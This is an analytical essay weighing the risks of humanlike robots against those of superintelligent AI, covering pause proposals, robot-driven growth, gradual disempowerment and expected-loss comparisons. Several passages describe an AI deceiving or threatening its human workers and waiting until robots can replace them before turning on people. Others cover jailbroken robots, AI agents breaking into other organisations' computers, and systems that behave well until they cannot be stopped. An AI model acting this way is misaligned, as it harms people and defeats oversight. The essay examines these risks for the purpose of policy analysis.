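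Independent inspectors could settle such questions. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company had started working with them by the end of November. A White House accord in September encouraged other companies to take similar steps, but it is voluntary.

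Amodei now wants Congress to require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments and tests by government agencies or licensed inspectors, who could block an unsafe model. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Under his proposals, companies would have to improve their safety measures before training or releasing models above certain capability levels, although he suggests no specific levels, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

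Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) consider Amodei's proposal too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says that nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so inspectors might approve dangerous work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has lobbied for contained none of the measures Amodei describes. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states might get ahead and people would lose the benefits of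 AI.

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, and how well a model predicts text is only indirect evidence of whether it can hack or deceive. UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

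If one country limits AI research, the work might move elsewhere. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop international tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They didn't ask for a pause, and The Decoder reports that they disagreed about what the tools should be. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for a ban on the grounds that no technical method exists for controlling machines vastly more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such restrictions would concentrate AI in a few hands and make societies less resilient.

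Controlling the supply of computer chips might make a pause in AI development enforceable. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a plan to stop making chips that can train leading models, while factories continue to make chips that can only run approved models. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. A secret project would also need hundreds of thousands of training chips for months or years, which would be hard to hide. The researchers behind the plan think such a pause could last a decade or more, but it would end sooner if better methods let people train powerful systems with far fewer chips. The United States and China would also have to cooperate. They agreed in 2024 that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they announced a channel for reporting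 AI incidents. By December, they had not agreed on any limit to how capable AI may become.

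## Are the two risks really separate?

Robots could give a superintelligent AI the means to survive without people, and a fault common to millions of robots could let the AI take control of them. The damage that ordinary robots might do to jobs, trust and politics could also add up to a catastrophe by itself. David Hanson, whose company made the robot Sophia, hopes instead that humanlike robots will make advanced AI safer. Most of these connections depend on robots' abilities rather than their appearance.

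### Robots as hands for software

A superintelligent AI in a data centre would need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and at present people supply all of them. If it killed everybody, the power stations would soon stop and so would the AI. Even an AI that cared nothing for people would therefore have a reason to keep its human workers alive. General-purpose robots would remove that reason, because they could repair the grid, make the chips and build more robots.

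An AI's dependence on people is only a partial safeguard. It would need the workers who kept it running but not the billions of other people, and it could pay, deceive or threaten those workers. Forethought's essay *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will direct human labour at first and rely on robots only later. But a system that planned to turn against people would have a reason to wait until robots could replace them, so how long the safeguard lasts depends heavily on how long those robots take to build.

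An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once robots can build more robots. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast that growth could be. He assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do and can operate machinery, but he doesn't assume superintelligence or any new technology. Today, anyone who builds a second factory needs a second workforce, and nobody can manufacture workers. If robots did the work, factories could produce their own workforce and growth would compound.

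Binder used the American government's tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, aluminium smelters need electricity, ore and machinery, and the makers of that machinery need aluminium. Other tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. Binder then used the mathematician John von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if all its workers were machines. He found that output could double about once a year.

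| Assumption | Time to double | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested | About 1 year | About 1,000-fold |
| All reinvested, with construction delays | Well under 2 years | Over 32-fold |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months | 64-fold |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 | About 30- to 100-fold |

These rates apply only to the automated part of the economy, which would start from almost nothing. Binder expects the economy's total output to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then double again in another two.

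Binder could multiply the cost of robots and their chips by ten without much effect on the calculated growth, because they make up such a small part of total output. A few jobs that only people could do wouldn't stop growth either. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

The assumption about AI is much less secure, since Binder himself says current systems are not close to doing all human work. His figures for robots are also optimistic. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked 4,000 hours a year at half a person's pace, which is closer to what the best factory humanoids manage now, it would take six months, not counting upkeep.

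The speed also depends on how much the owners reinvest. Binder thinks they would reinvest most of their output for fear of falling behind their rivals. In Forethought's *how fast is post agi growth*, an interview about the estimate, he argues that people in a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. A bridge built to last a century is a poor investment if the same steel could go into machines that double in number every year.

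Small differences in how fast shipments grow have large effects. If makers shipped 750,000 humanoids in 2030, as IDC forecasts, and shipments then doubled every year, they would ship about 770 million in 2040. If shipments doubled every 20 months instead, they would ship 48 million. The 750,000 robots shipped in 2030 would almost certainly be too few to run the world's power stations and chip factories, but even 48 million might be enough if they had the skill.

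None of these robots would need to look human. Binder expects mostly mechanical arms, driverless excavators and manipulators on wheeled or other mobile bases, with tools attached directly to the arm because no human hand has to hold them. A human appearance could help an AI that still had to deal with people in person, perhaps to rent a warehouse, but the AI could hire someone to do that instead.

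### One fault in every robot

An AI might not have to build its own robots if it could take over other people's. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree models that let an attacker take control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. Unitree later said it had completed most of the repairs. The flaw affected four-legged robots as well as humanoids, so it didn't depend on a robot looking human.

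A fault can also reach every robot through an ordinary software update. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. A similar crash in robots could injure someone, for example if a robot was carrying a patient down stairs when it failed.

Suppose hospitals use 10,000 robots, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous failure in any year. If the failures are independent, there will be about ten a year, and hospitals can deal with them one at a time. If all the robots share a single fault with the same chance of appearing, nothing will happen in 999 years out of 1,000, and in the remaining year all 10,000 will fail together. Both cases average ten failures a year, but no hospital system could cope with 10,000 failures at once. With a shared fault, the safety record would also be misleading, because the robots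 would probably look perfectly safe for decades.

Robots from different manufacturers may share a fault if they run on the same AI model. Perlo and colleagues report that robots controlled by language models inherit the models' weakness to "jailbreaking", in which somebody words a request to get around the safety rules. A jailbroken robot could deliberately collide with a person, rather than just produce forbidden text as a chatbot would. Some newer models combine vision with language, so an attacker might also mislead a robot through what it sees. Robots can also show poor judgement without being attacked. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that doesn't recognise that it shouldn't put a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Every robot with the same software would probably make the same mistake.

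Being identical has advantages as well. A manufacturer can correct a fault in every robot overnight, whereas nobody can stop all human drivers from looking at their phones. Manufacturers can also test an update on a few hundred robots first, and hospitals can buy from several suppliers. These precautions work well against accidents but less well against an intelligent attacker, who could keep a flaw secret until most of the robots had it.

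A superintelligent AI would presumably be very good at finding flaws shared by many robots. Much weaker systems can already break into other people's computers, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A million hijacked household robots could injure many people even if they couldn't run a coal mine or a chip factory. An AI could therefore use shared flaws to do harm well before robots made it able to operate without people. The robots' appearance would make little difference, since a plain machine that helps someone out of the bath is as physically close to them as a lifelike one.

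### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control of their future without any machine trying to seize it. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace people. Companies would replace workers to save money, and those workers would lose their bargaining power as well as their wages. AI systems would produce more and more of what people read and watch. Until now, a culture that taught its members not to work or eat would have died out with them, but machines could keep such a culture going.

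The state would also change once it no longer needed its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers. Binder points out that rulers with enough oil money can already ignore their people. Full automation, he writes, "could make every state a petrostate". Citizens with less political influence would find it harder to get laws passed that protected their incomes, and with less money they would lose still more influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this decline could become permanent and even end in human extinction, because people need a great deal of land and energy that machines could put to other uses.

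The early stages might look like success. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. A manager who lets an AI make more of the decisions may win customers from a slower rival, which gives the rival a reason to do the same.

The most common objection is that people would still own the machines. In an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, Rob Wiblin suggested that people wouldn't become poorer if they owned all the AI systems, since they would receive all the profits. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, argues that if AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If the systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. People with money would also decide which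 films and books were worth making, even if AI made them all.

Binder's growth rates show how much depends on who controls the machines. Suppose machines answerable to nobody control 1 per cent of productive capacity and reinvest everything they produce, so their capacity doubles every year. People own the other 99 per cent but consume half of what it produces, so their capacity doubles every 20 months. The machines would control more than half of the total after about 17 years, even though people would own around 1,000 times as much as at the start. Taxing half of the machines' output and spending the revenue on consumption would slow their growth to the same pace as people's and hold their share at 1 per cent.

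That example requires some machines to escape human ownership, and the notes argue that competition wouldn't cause this, because an investor can let an AI manage a fund without letting it keep the money. The notes conclude that gradual disempowerment is more likely to leave a few rich and powerful people in charge than to leave nobody in charge. For those people to be disempowered too, they would have to keep competing until they lost control, even though they would number only a few dozen and honest AI advisers could warn them. The notes estimate that this is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

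This is a strong objection to the claim that everybody would lose power, but people who own nothing could still lose theirs. If a few owners kept everyone else powerless permanently, that could still count as an existential catastrophe. The objection may also be too optimistic about cooperation. Duvenaud argues that competition could push people into a race to the bottom even if each had a perfectly loyal AI. The United States and China have not yet agreed on limits to AI.

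Voters might intervene before that happened. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. They probably will at first, but a government that had replaced its officials and police with machines could more easily ignore an election.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind describe people as onlookers, because they include the feedback that makes each loss worse but leave out the resistance that might reverse it. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently.

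He is right that people would resist, as Hyundai's workers already have, but they might not win. Jedlička concedes that the Luddites had little lasting effect, and strikes work best while employers still need the strikers. Differences between countries may not last either, if those that automate fully become much richer and better armed than those that refuse. Jedlička also expects the fear of advanced AI to cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, so resistance could do a lot of damage even if it prevented gradual disempowerment.

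### A collapse with many causes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another way smaller harms could add up. The decisive hypothesis, as she calls it, is that an existential catastrophe would come from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the world's resources. The accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions would weaken society until some event triggered an irreversible collapse. Under gradual disempowerment, by contrast, factories and governments might work better than ever while ceasing to serve people.

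Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in this one nobody trusts what they hear, so governments can't coordinate a response when markets crash and riots break out. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

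Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Survivors would still have books, tools and farmland to rebuild with. Her scenario is a convincing route to an enormous disaster, but the disaster would be existential only if something further happened, such as a war that left the planet barely habitable.

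Another objection is that nobody could predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic, and that regulators could watch for warning signs as they do in banking. But they would need to know what level of distrust or unemployment is dangerous, which she leaves to later research.

A weakness of the decisive hypothesis, as Kasirzadeh describes it, is that it assumes a superintelligent AI would have access to nearly every important system and that nothing would check its growth. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute both assumptions. The two hypotheses can also both be true. A society that had lost trust in officials and experts would be worse at stopping a superintelligent AI.

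The most complete form of gradual disempowerment requires robots that can do physical work. If AI could do only office work, employers would still need builders and nurses, and governments would still need soldiers. Kasirzadeh's scenario, however, doesn't need robots, because software causes nearly all of its disruptions.

A human appearance could matter in both, though less directly. Robots that passed for people would add to the distrust in Kasirzadeh's scenario. They could also weaken the argument that people will always own the machines. The notes on gradual disempowerment suggest that AI systems might come to own capital as a side effect of people's growing sympathy for them. People could feel more sympathy for a robot with a human face than for a program, and the robot's owner might campaign for its right to keep what it earned. Jedlička expects AI in family life and care to produce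 strong attachment in some people and hostility in others, so lifelike robots might also strengthen the opposition.

### Would humanlike robots make AI safer?

Hanson argues that engineers have a moral reason to build robots in human form. In an essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Will building humanlike robots promote friendly AI?*, he warns that "if we do not humanize our intelligent machines, then they may eventually be dangerous". In his view, people can live in peace with truly intelligent machines only if the machines have a humanlike character, with compassion for people and feelings that people can understand. He thinks it will be too late to ask for these traits once the machines are intelligent, so he wants people to start raising robots now as kind and loving members of the family.

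Hanson has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since his company sells humanlike robots, but that doesn't make it wrong. His point about timing is sound, because it would be much harder to correct a system's goals once it could resist correction. But he treats a human body, a human upbringing and a human character as if they were the same thing. Only the character would make a machine safe, so his argument works only if the body or the upbringing helps to produce that character.

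There is little reason to think a human body would make an AI safer. Chimpanzees look far more like people than dogs do, yet dogs are much safer to live with. Travis, a chimpanzee who grew up in a family home in Connecticut, mauled and nearly killed his owner's friend in 2009. Dogs are safer because people bred them for tameness over thousands of years. Kuhns hopes to domesticate AI by giving it a human body and senses, but this overlooks the role of breeding. The nearest equivalent for AI is training, in which engineers keep the versions of a system that behave well, and they can train a system that has no body.

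Upbringing is a more promising idea. A robot that lived with a family would learn a lot about what upsets people and what they want but don't say. But a system can understand what people want without caring about it. Children usually learn to care partly because they are born with a capacity for sympathy, which a robot would lack unless its makers found a way to supply it. Even children raised with love sometimes become cruel adults, and few of them gain the power that a superintelligent AI might have.

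Language models already provide a partial test of whether learning from people is enough to make a system safe, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and companies train them to be considerate. They are often kind in conversation, but some have also broken into other organisations' computers to complete a task. This suggests that learning from people isn't enough, though Hanson could reply that reading about people is very different from growing up with them.

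If one robot really learned to care about people, its maker could copy its software into a million others, which could make a good upbringing extremely valuable. But if the robot had only learned to appear caring, the maker would be copying the appearance, and a gentle face would make the mistake harder to notice. Hanson wants robots to express their feelings in ways people understand. That would help if a robot's face reliably showed what it was going to do, but engineers can program a smile separately from the software that chooses the robot's actions.

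The Foresight Institute concluded only that humanlike robots might be one of several paths to safe AI worth investigating. Researchers could test this by training copies of the same model in humanlike robots living with families, in plain robots living with similar families, and through text alone. They could then put each copy in situations where harming somebody would help it finish a task and nobody seemed to be watching. If the plain robots behaved as well as the humanlike ones, the human form would have added nothing to safety. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

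## How can two such different risks be weighed?

Lost wages, lonelier old people and human extinction have no obvious unit in common. We can compare them by expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, if we measure size as the share of the value of people's lives that the harm would destroy. The hard part is deciding whose lives to include and how far to trust the numbers.

### A break-even sum

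Suppose that only people now alive count, and that all their lives are worth the same. Extinction would destroy the whole value of those lives, so a danger with probability p of causing it has an expected loss of p times that value. A harm that is certain to happen, and that takes a share f of the value of every life, has an expected loss of f times the same value. The two are equal when

f = p

By this measure, a 1 per cent chance of extinction is as bad as a guaranteed loss of 1 per cent of the value of everyone's life.

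A loss of 1 per cent is large if everybody suffers it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the average person's remaining life at about 40 years, and 1 per cent of that is nearly five months. The table applies the same calculation to eight billion people at three probabilities.

| Chance of extinction | Equivalent number of certain deaths | Equivalent loss of life for everybody |
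|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | About two weeks |
| 1% | 80 million | Nearly five months |
| 10% | 800 million | Four years |

The median answers in the surveys range from 0.38 to 10 per cent, though for somewhat different events, so the choice of survey can change the result 26-fold.

Robots could reduce the value of a life without shortening it. Health economists sometimes measure how bad an illness is by asking patients how many years of life they would give up to be cured, and researchers could ask a similar question about robots. Someone who would give up five months to avoid living among machines that pass for people puts the loss at about 1 per cent. For now the answers would be guesses, because hardly anybody has lived with a humanlike robot, even an imperfect one.

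Most harms are uncertain and affect only some people. If there were a 50 per cent chance that robots would harm a tenth of humanity, each of those people would have to lose 20 per cent of the value of their life for the expected harm to equal that of a 1 per cent chance of extinction (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01).

A test of Kuhns's suggestion should also count only the harm that a human appearance adds. Suppose humanlike robots would reduce the value of people's lives by 3 per cent, and equally capable robots with plain metal faces would reduce it by 2.5 per cent. Only the remaining 0.5 per cent would be a reason to fear the humanlike ones more.

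If AI left people comfortable but permanently powerless, those now alive would lose much less than everything. A 1 per cent chance of that outcome would therefore match a smaller certain harm than a 1 per cent chance of losing everything would.

### If future generations count

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everybody who might have been born later. Let k be the number of future people for each person alive now, and suppose that their lives would be just as valuable. If the harm from robots ended with the present generation, the break-even point would become

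f = p × (1 + k)

If there are ten future people for each person now alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction is as bad as a certain loss of 11 per cent of the value of all present lives. If there are 1,000 for each, or eight trillion in all, even a 0.1 per cent chance is slightly worse than losing the entire value of all present lives, and so worse than any harm limited to the present generation.

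But if every later generation lost the same share f because of robots, counting future people would add equally to both sides of the comparison, and the break-even point would return to f = p. Anyone who cares about the distant future therefore needs to know both how bad the robots' harm would be at first and how long it would last.

### What the sum leaves out

Expected loss doesn't show which danger people should work on first. Starting with the danger that will arrive sooner lets people learn more about the later one before they deal with it, but work on the later one may still need to start first if it will take longer. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord explains that early work is more likely to aim at the wrong target, but it is also easier to change direction early, and some work has to happen in sequence. If a safety problem needs four stages of research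 that take three years each, a government that starts nine years before the deadline can't make up the time by hiring more people.

It also matters whether people can undo the harm. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) calls harms "endurable" if people can recover from them or cope with them, and "terminal" if they kill their victims or cripple them permanently. He counts even a conventional world war as endurable for humanity, though not for those it kills. Societies have learned to handle car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, but that can't work for extinction because nobody would be left to learn from it.

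Trial and error can greatly reduce a loss. Suppose that companion robots lower the value of life by 1 per cent while people use them. Someone with 40 years left would lose 1 per cent of the value of their remaining life if the harm lasted throughout, but only 0.1 per cent if the government corrected the problem after four years. The smaller loss would match a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction rather than a 1 per cent chance.

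A harm that people can correct may still last a long time. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Somebody has to notice the harm and have the power to end it, and companies that profit from robots might resist.

Developers of advanced AI can also learn from small failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but those lessons help only if strong systems fail in the same ways as weak ones. Developers would get no useful warning from a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it.

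People also understand some harms better than others. Economists have measured what industrial robots did to wages, but nobody has observed a superintelligent system. Better measurement makes an estimate more reliable without making the harm worse. When a harm is poorly understood, it often makes sense to do cheap research before spending heavily on a remedy.

Finally, extra effort may reduce one danger much more than the other. *A critique of The Precipice* describes a framework that estimates the value of extra resources from a problem's importance, its tractability (how far effort can reduce it) and its neglectedness (how little others are already doing about it).

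Suppose one danger has an expected loss of 100 and another has an expected loss of 1. If $10 million would reduce the first by 0.01 per cent, it would prevent a loss of 0.01. If the same money would reduce the second by 5 per cent, it would prevent a loss of 0.05, five times as much. The money should therefore go first to the second danger, even though it is a hundred times smaller. Once the cheap remedies were in place, the next $10 million might do more good against the larger danger.

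### Whose lives should count?

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord give great weight to people who haven't been born yet. In Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*, Ord compares a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everybody. The second would kill only about 80 million more people, but it would also prevent trillions of future lives, whereas survivors of the first might rebuild. The best argument for this view is that a person's suffering or happiness doesn't matter less because of when they live, just as it doesn't matter less because of where they live.

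Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, according to a review of his book *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of this risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it.

If humanity has a one in six chance of ending in every century, it can expect to survive about five more. If people removed all the danger from this century but later ones stayed as dangerous, the expected number would rise to six. At a risk of one in 100 per century, it would rise from 99 to 100. Removing this century's risk gains one century either way, which is valuable but hardly astronomical. The gain would be vastly larger only if humanity became much safer afterwards. Ord thinks it must, because it can't survive such high risk for long, but needing to become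 safer doesn't mean that it will.

Even people who think the far future is important disagree about what to prioritise. Bostrom's suggested rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* points out that this makes most sense if nearly all possible futures are either very good or very bad. A longer paper on the same subject, *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), argues that people can also shape the distant future through the values, institutions and distributions of power that become locked in. If robots helped a ruler entrench a regime, the harm could last for a very long time even though humanity survived.

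Other people put those now alive first, because a worker who loses her job has a complaint, while someone who is never born isn't there to miss anything. This is the best reason for giving present harms priority, and it seems to favour attention to wages and loneliness over distant catastrophes. But an AI catastrophe could also kill people now alive, so this view still gives weight to extinction and leaves out only the loss of future generations.

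The same view can lead to a conclusion that many of its supporters would dislike. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He supposes that superintelligent AI could cure ageing and raise average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it would kill everybody at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

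(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as x is below about 97 per cent. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

Hardly anyone would accept a 97 per cent chance of immediate death for a small chance of living 1,400 years, so Bostrom adds other factors, such as caring less about years in the distant future. If people discount each future year by 3 per cent, and the yearly chance of death is constant before and after the launch, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. He also allows for delays while safety research advances, and finds that waits of less than ten years are usually best. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for rushing ahead abhorrent in present circumstances.

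Bostrom's calculation includes benefits, which expected loss leaves out. The greater of two risks can still be worth taking, as heart surgery may be for a patient who would otherwise die soon. If the comparison includes the cures that AI might bring, it should also include the comfort and care that robots might give people.

The main problem with counting only existing people is that it ignores everyone born later. Suppose a factory's waste would make the Earth uninhabitable in 150 years. Nobody alive today would suffer, so on this view running the factory would not be wrong.

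A third group distrusts any calculation that multiplies a tiny or invented probability by a vast loss. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow with a trillion happy lives. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you multiply the probability by the payoff, he can always promise enough to outweigh your doubts. Similarly, anyone could justify any amount of spending by imagining a large enough disaster. The lack of past cases makes this worse, because nobody can show that a forecaster who says one in a million should have said one in a billion.

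Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned put the risk at about one in 100. Without precise statistics, the managers still had to decide whether to launch.

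Price suggests commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very rough guide to how safe AI ought to be. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is 38,000 times that rate. Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry in general, but thinks it doesn't apply to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

This answers the objection for the total risk, but not always for what one project can achieve. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) uses bed nets against malaria as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near future. Suppose nets save one life for every $5,000, so that $1 billion saves 200,000 people. If we count only people now alive, the same money spent on AI safety would have to reduce the chance of extinction by one in 40,000 to do as well. If we count 1,000 future people for each person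 alive, a reduction of one in 40 million would be enough. Nobody could measure such a small change, and a project that was supposed to achieve it could easily achieve nothing or make matters worse.

People who refuse to multiply each danger's probability by its harm still have to decide how much to spend on it. If a government spends nothing on a danger because its probability is unknown, it acts as though the probability were zero. Price's principle is a reason to pay attention to such a danger, but Dennett's warning that counterfeit people could end civilisation would also meet a low threshold for attention. The principle doesn't settle how to divide effort between two dangers that both deserve some.

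### Do the two worries compete for attention?

Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* argues that fear of a cataclysm obscures the slow loss of human judgement and other skills.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

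Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms by 0.18 points. That fits the argument in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that one fear about AI tends to strengthen another.

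In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't immediately make people worry less about other dangers. They can't show what years of news coverage would do, or how editors and legislators divide their time. A regulator with twenty inspectors has to choose how many to send to robot factories and how many to AI laboratories. But some measures would help with both dangers. Checking a robot's software for hidden loyalties, for example, could help prevent both a coup and a takeover by AI.

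Public concern is a poor guide to the size of a risk. Participants thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact, if they happened, as roughly equal. This is probably because a ten-point scale leaves too little room between a serious harm and the end of humanity, not because people think extinction is about as bad as biased software.

People may also find it easier to care about nearby harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Concern rises when messages mention harm to jobs, relationships or mental health, which people also associate with robots. The paper includes a test of messages on 1,063 people. The researchers work for campaigning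 and policy organisations, so they have a professional interest in which messages work.

### Can evidence settle the disagreement?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined where optimists and pessimists about AI differ. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared opposing arguments and classified each disagreement as being about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values.

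On existential risk, two-thirds of the basic disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11 per cent concerned values. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. On jobs, nearly half of the basic disagreements concerned forecasts, such as whether new jobs will again replace old ones.

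Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the debate about relationships than in the other two, but the researchers had too few arguments to rule out chance. For example, Kuyda, who founded Replika, says that chatbots can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is as valuable as human company.

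The study covers only podcast guests, who may argue differently from other people, and language models classified the disagreements. Two human reviewers checked the extraction of 200 chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196 of them, but they did not check the classifications.

If the pattern holds more widely, research could, at least in principle, narrow the dispute over superintelligence by showing whether control methods work on increasingly capable systems. Even a perfect trial of companion robots might settle less, because two people could agree on how often a widow talks to her robot and how lonely she feels but still disagree about whether she has lost anything. They would then use different values for the same harm in the break-even calculation.

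The table sets out what evidence would help with each criterion. Much of it doesn't exist yet.

| Criterion | Evidence about humanlike robots | Evidence about superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Sales figures, and tests of how often people mistake robots for humans | Forecasts with a good record on AI, and tests of whether capable systems resist correction |
| Size for people now alive | Long trials that compare humanlike robots with plain ones | Detailed scenarios that show how many people would die or lose power |
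| Effect on future generations | Signs that the damage would continue after the first generation of owners | Reasons to think that survivors could not rebuild or regain control |
| Timing | The date when makers can produce convincing robots in large numbers | The date when AI can improve itself without human help |
| Reversibility | Places where new rules reduced a harm that robots had caused | Tests of whether people can stop or correct systems that know they are under threat |
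| Understanding | Repeated studies with real robots instead of photographs and videos | Studies of whether failures in weak systems predict failures in stronger ones |
| Effect of extra effort | Trials of how much marking and limits on manipulation reduce harm, and at what cost | Measurements of how much safety research, inspections and pauses reduce dangerous behaviour |
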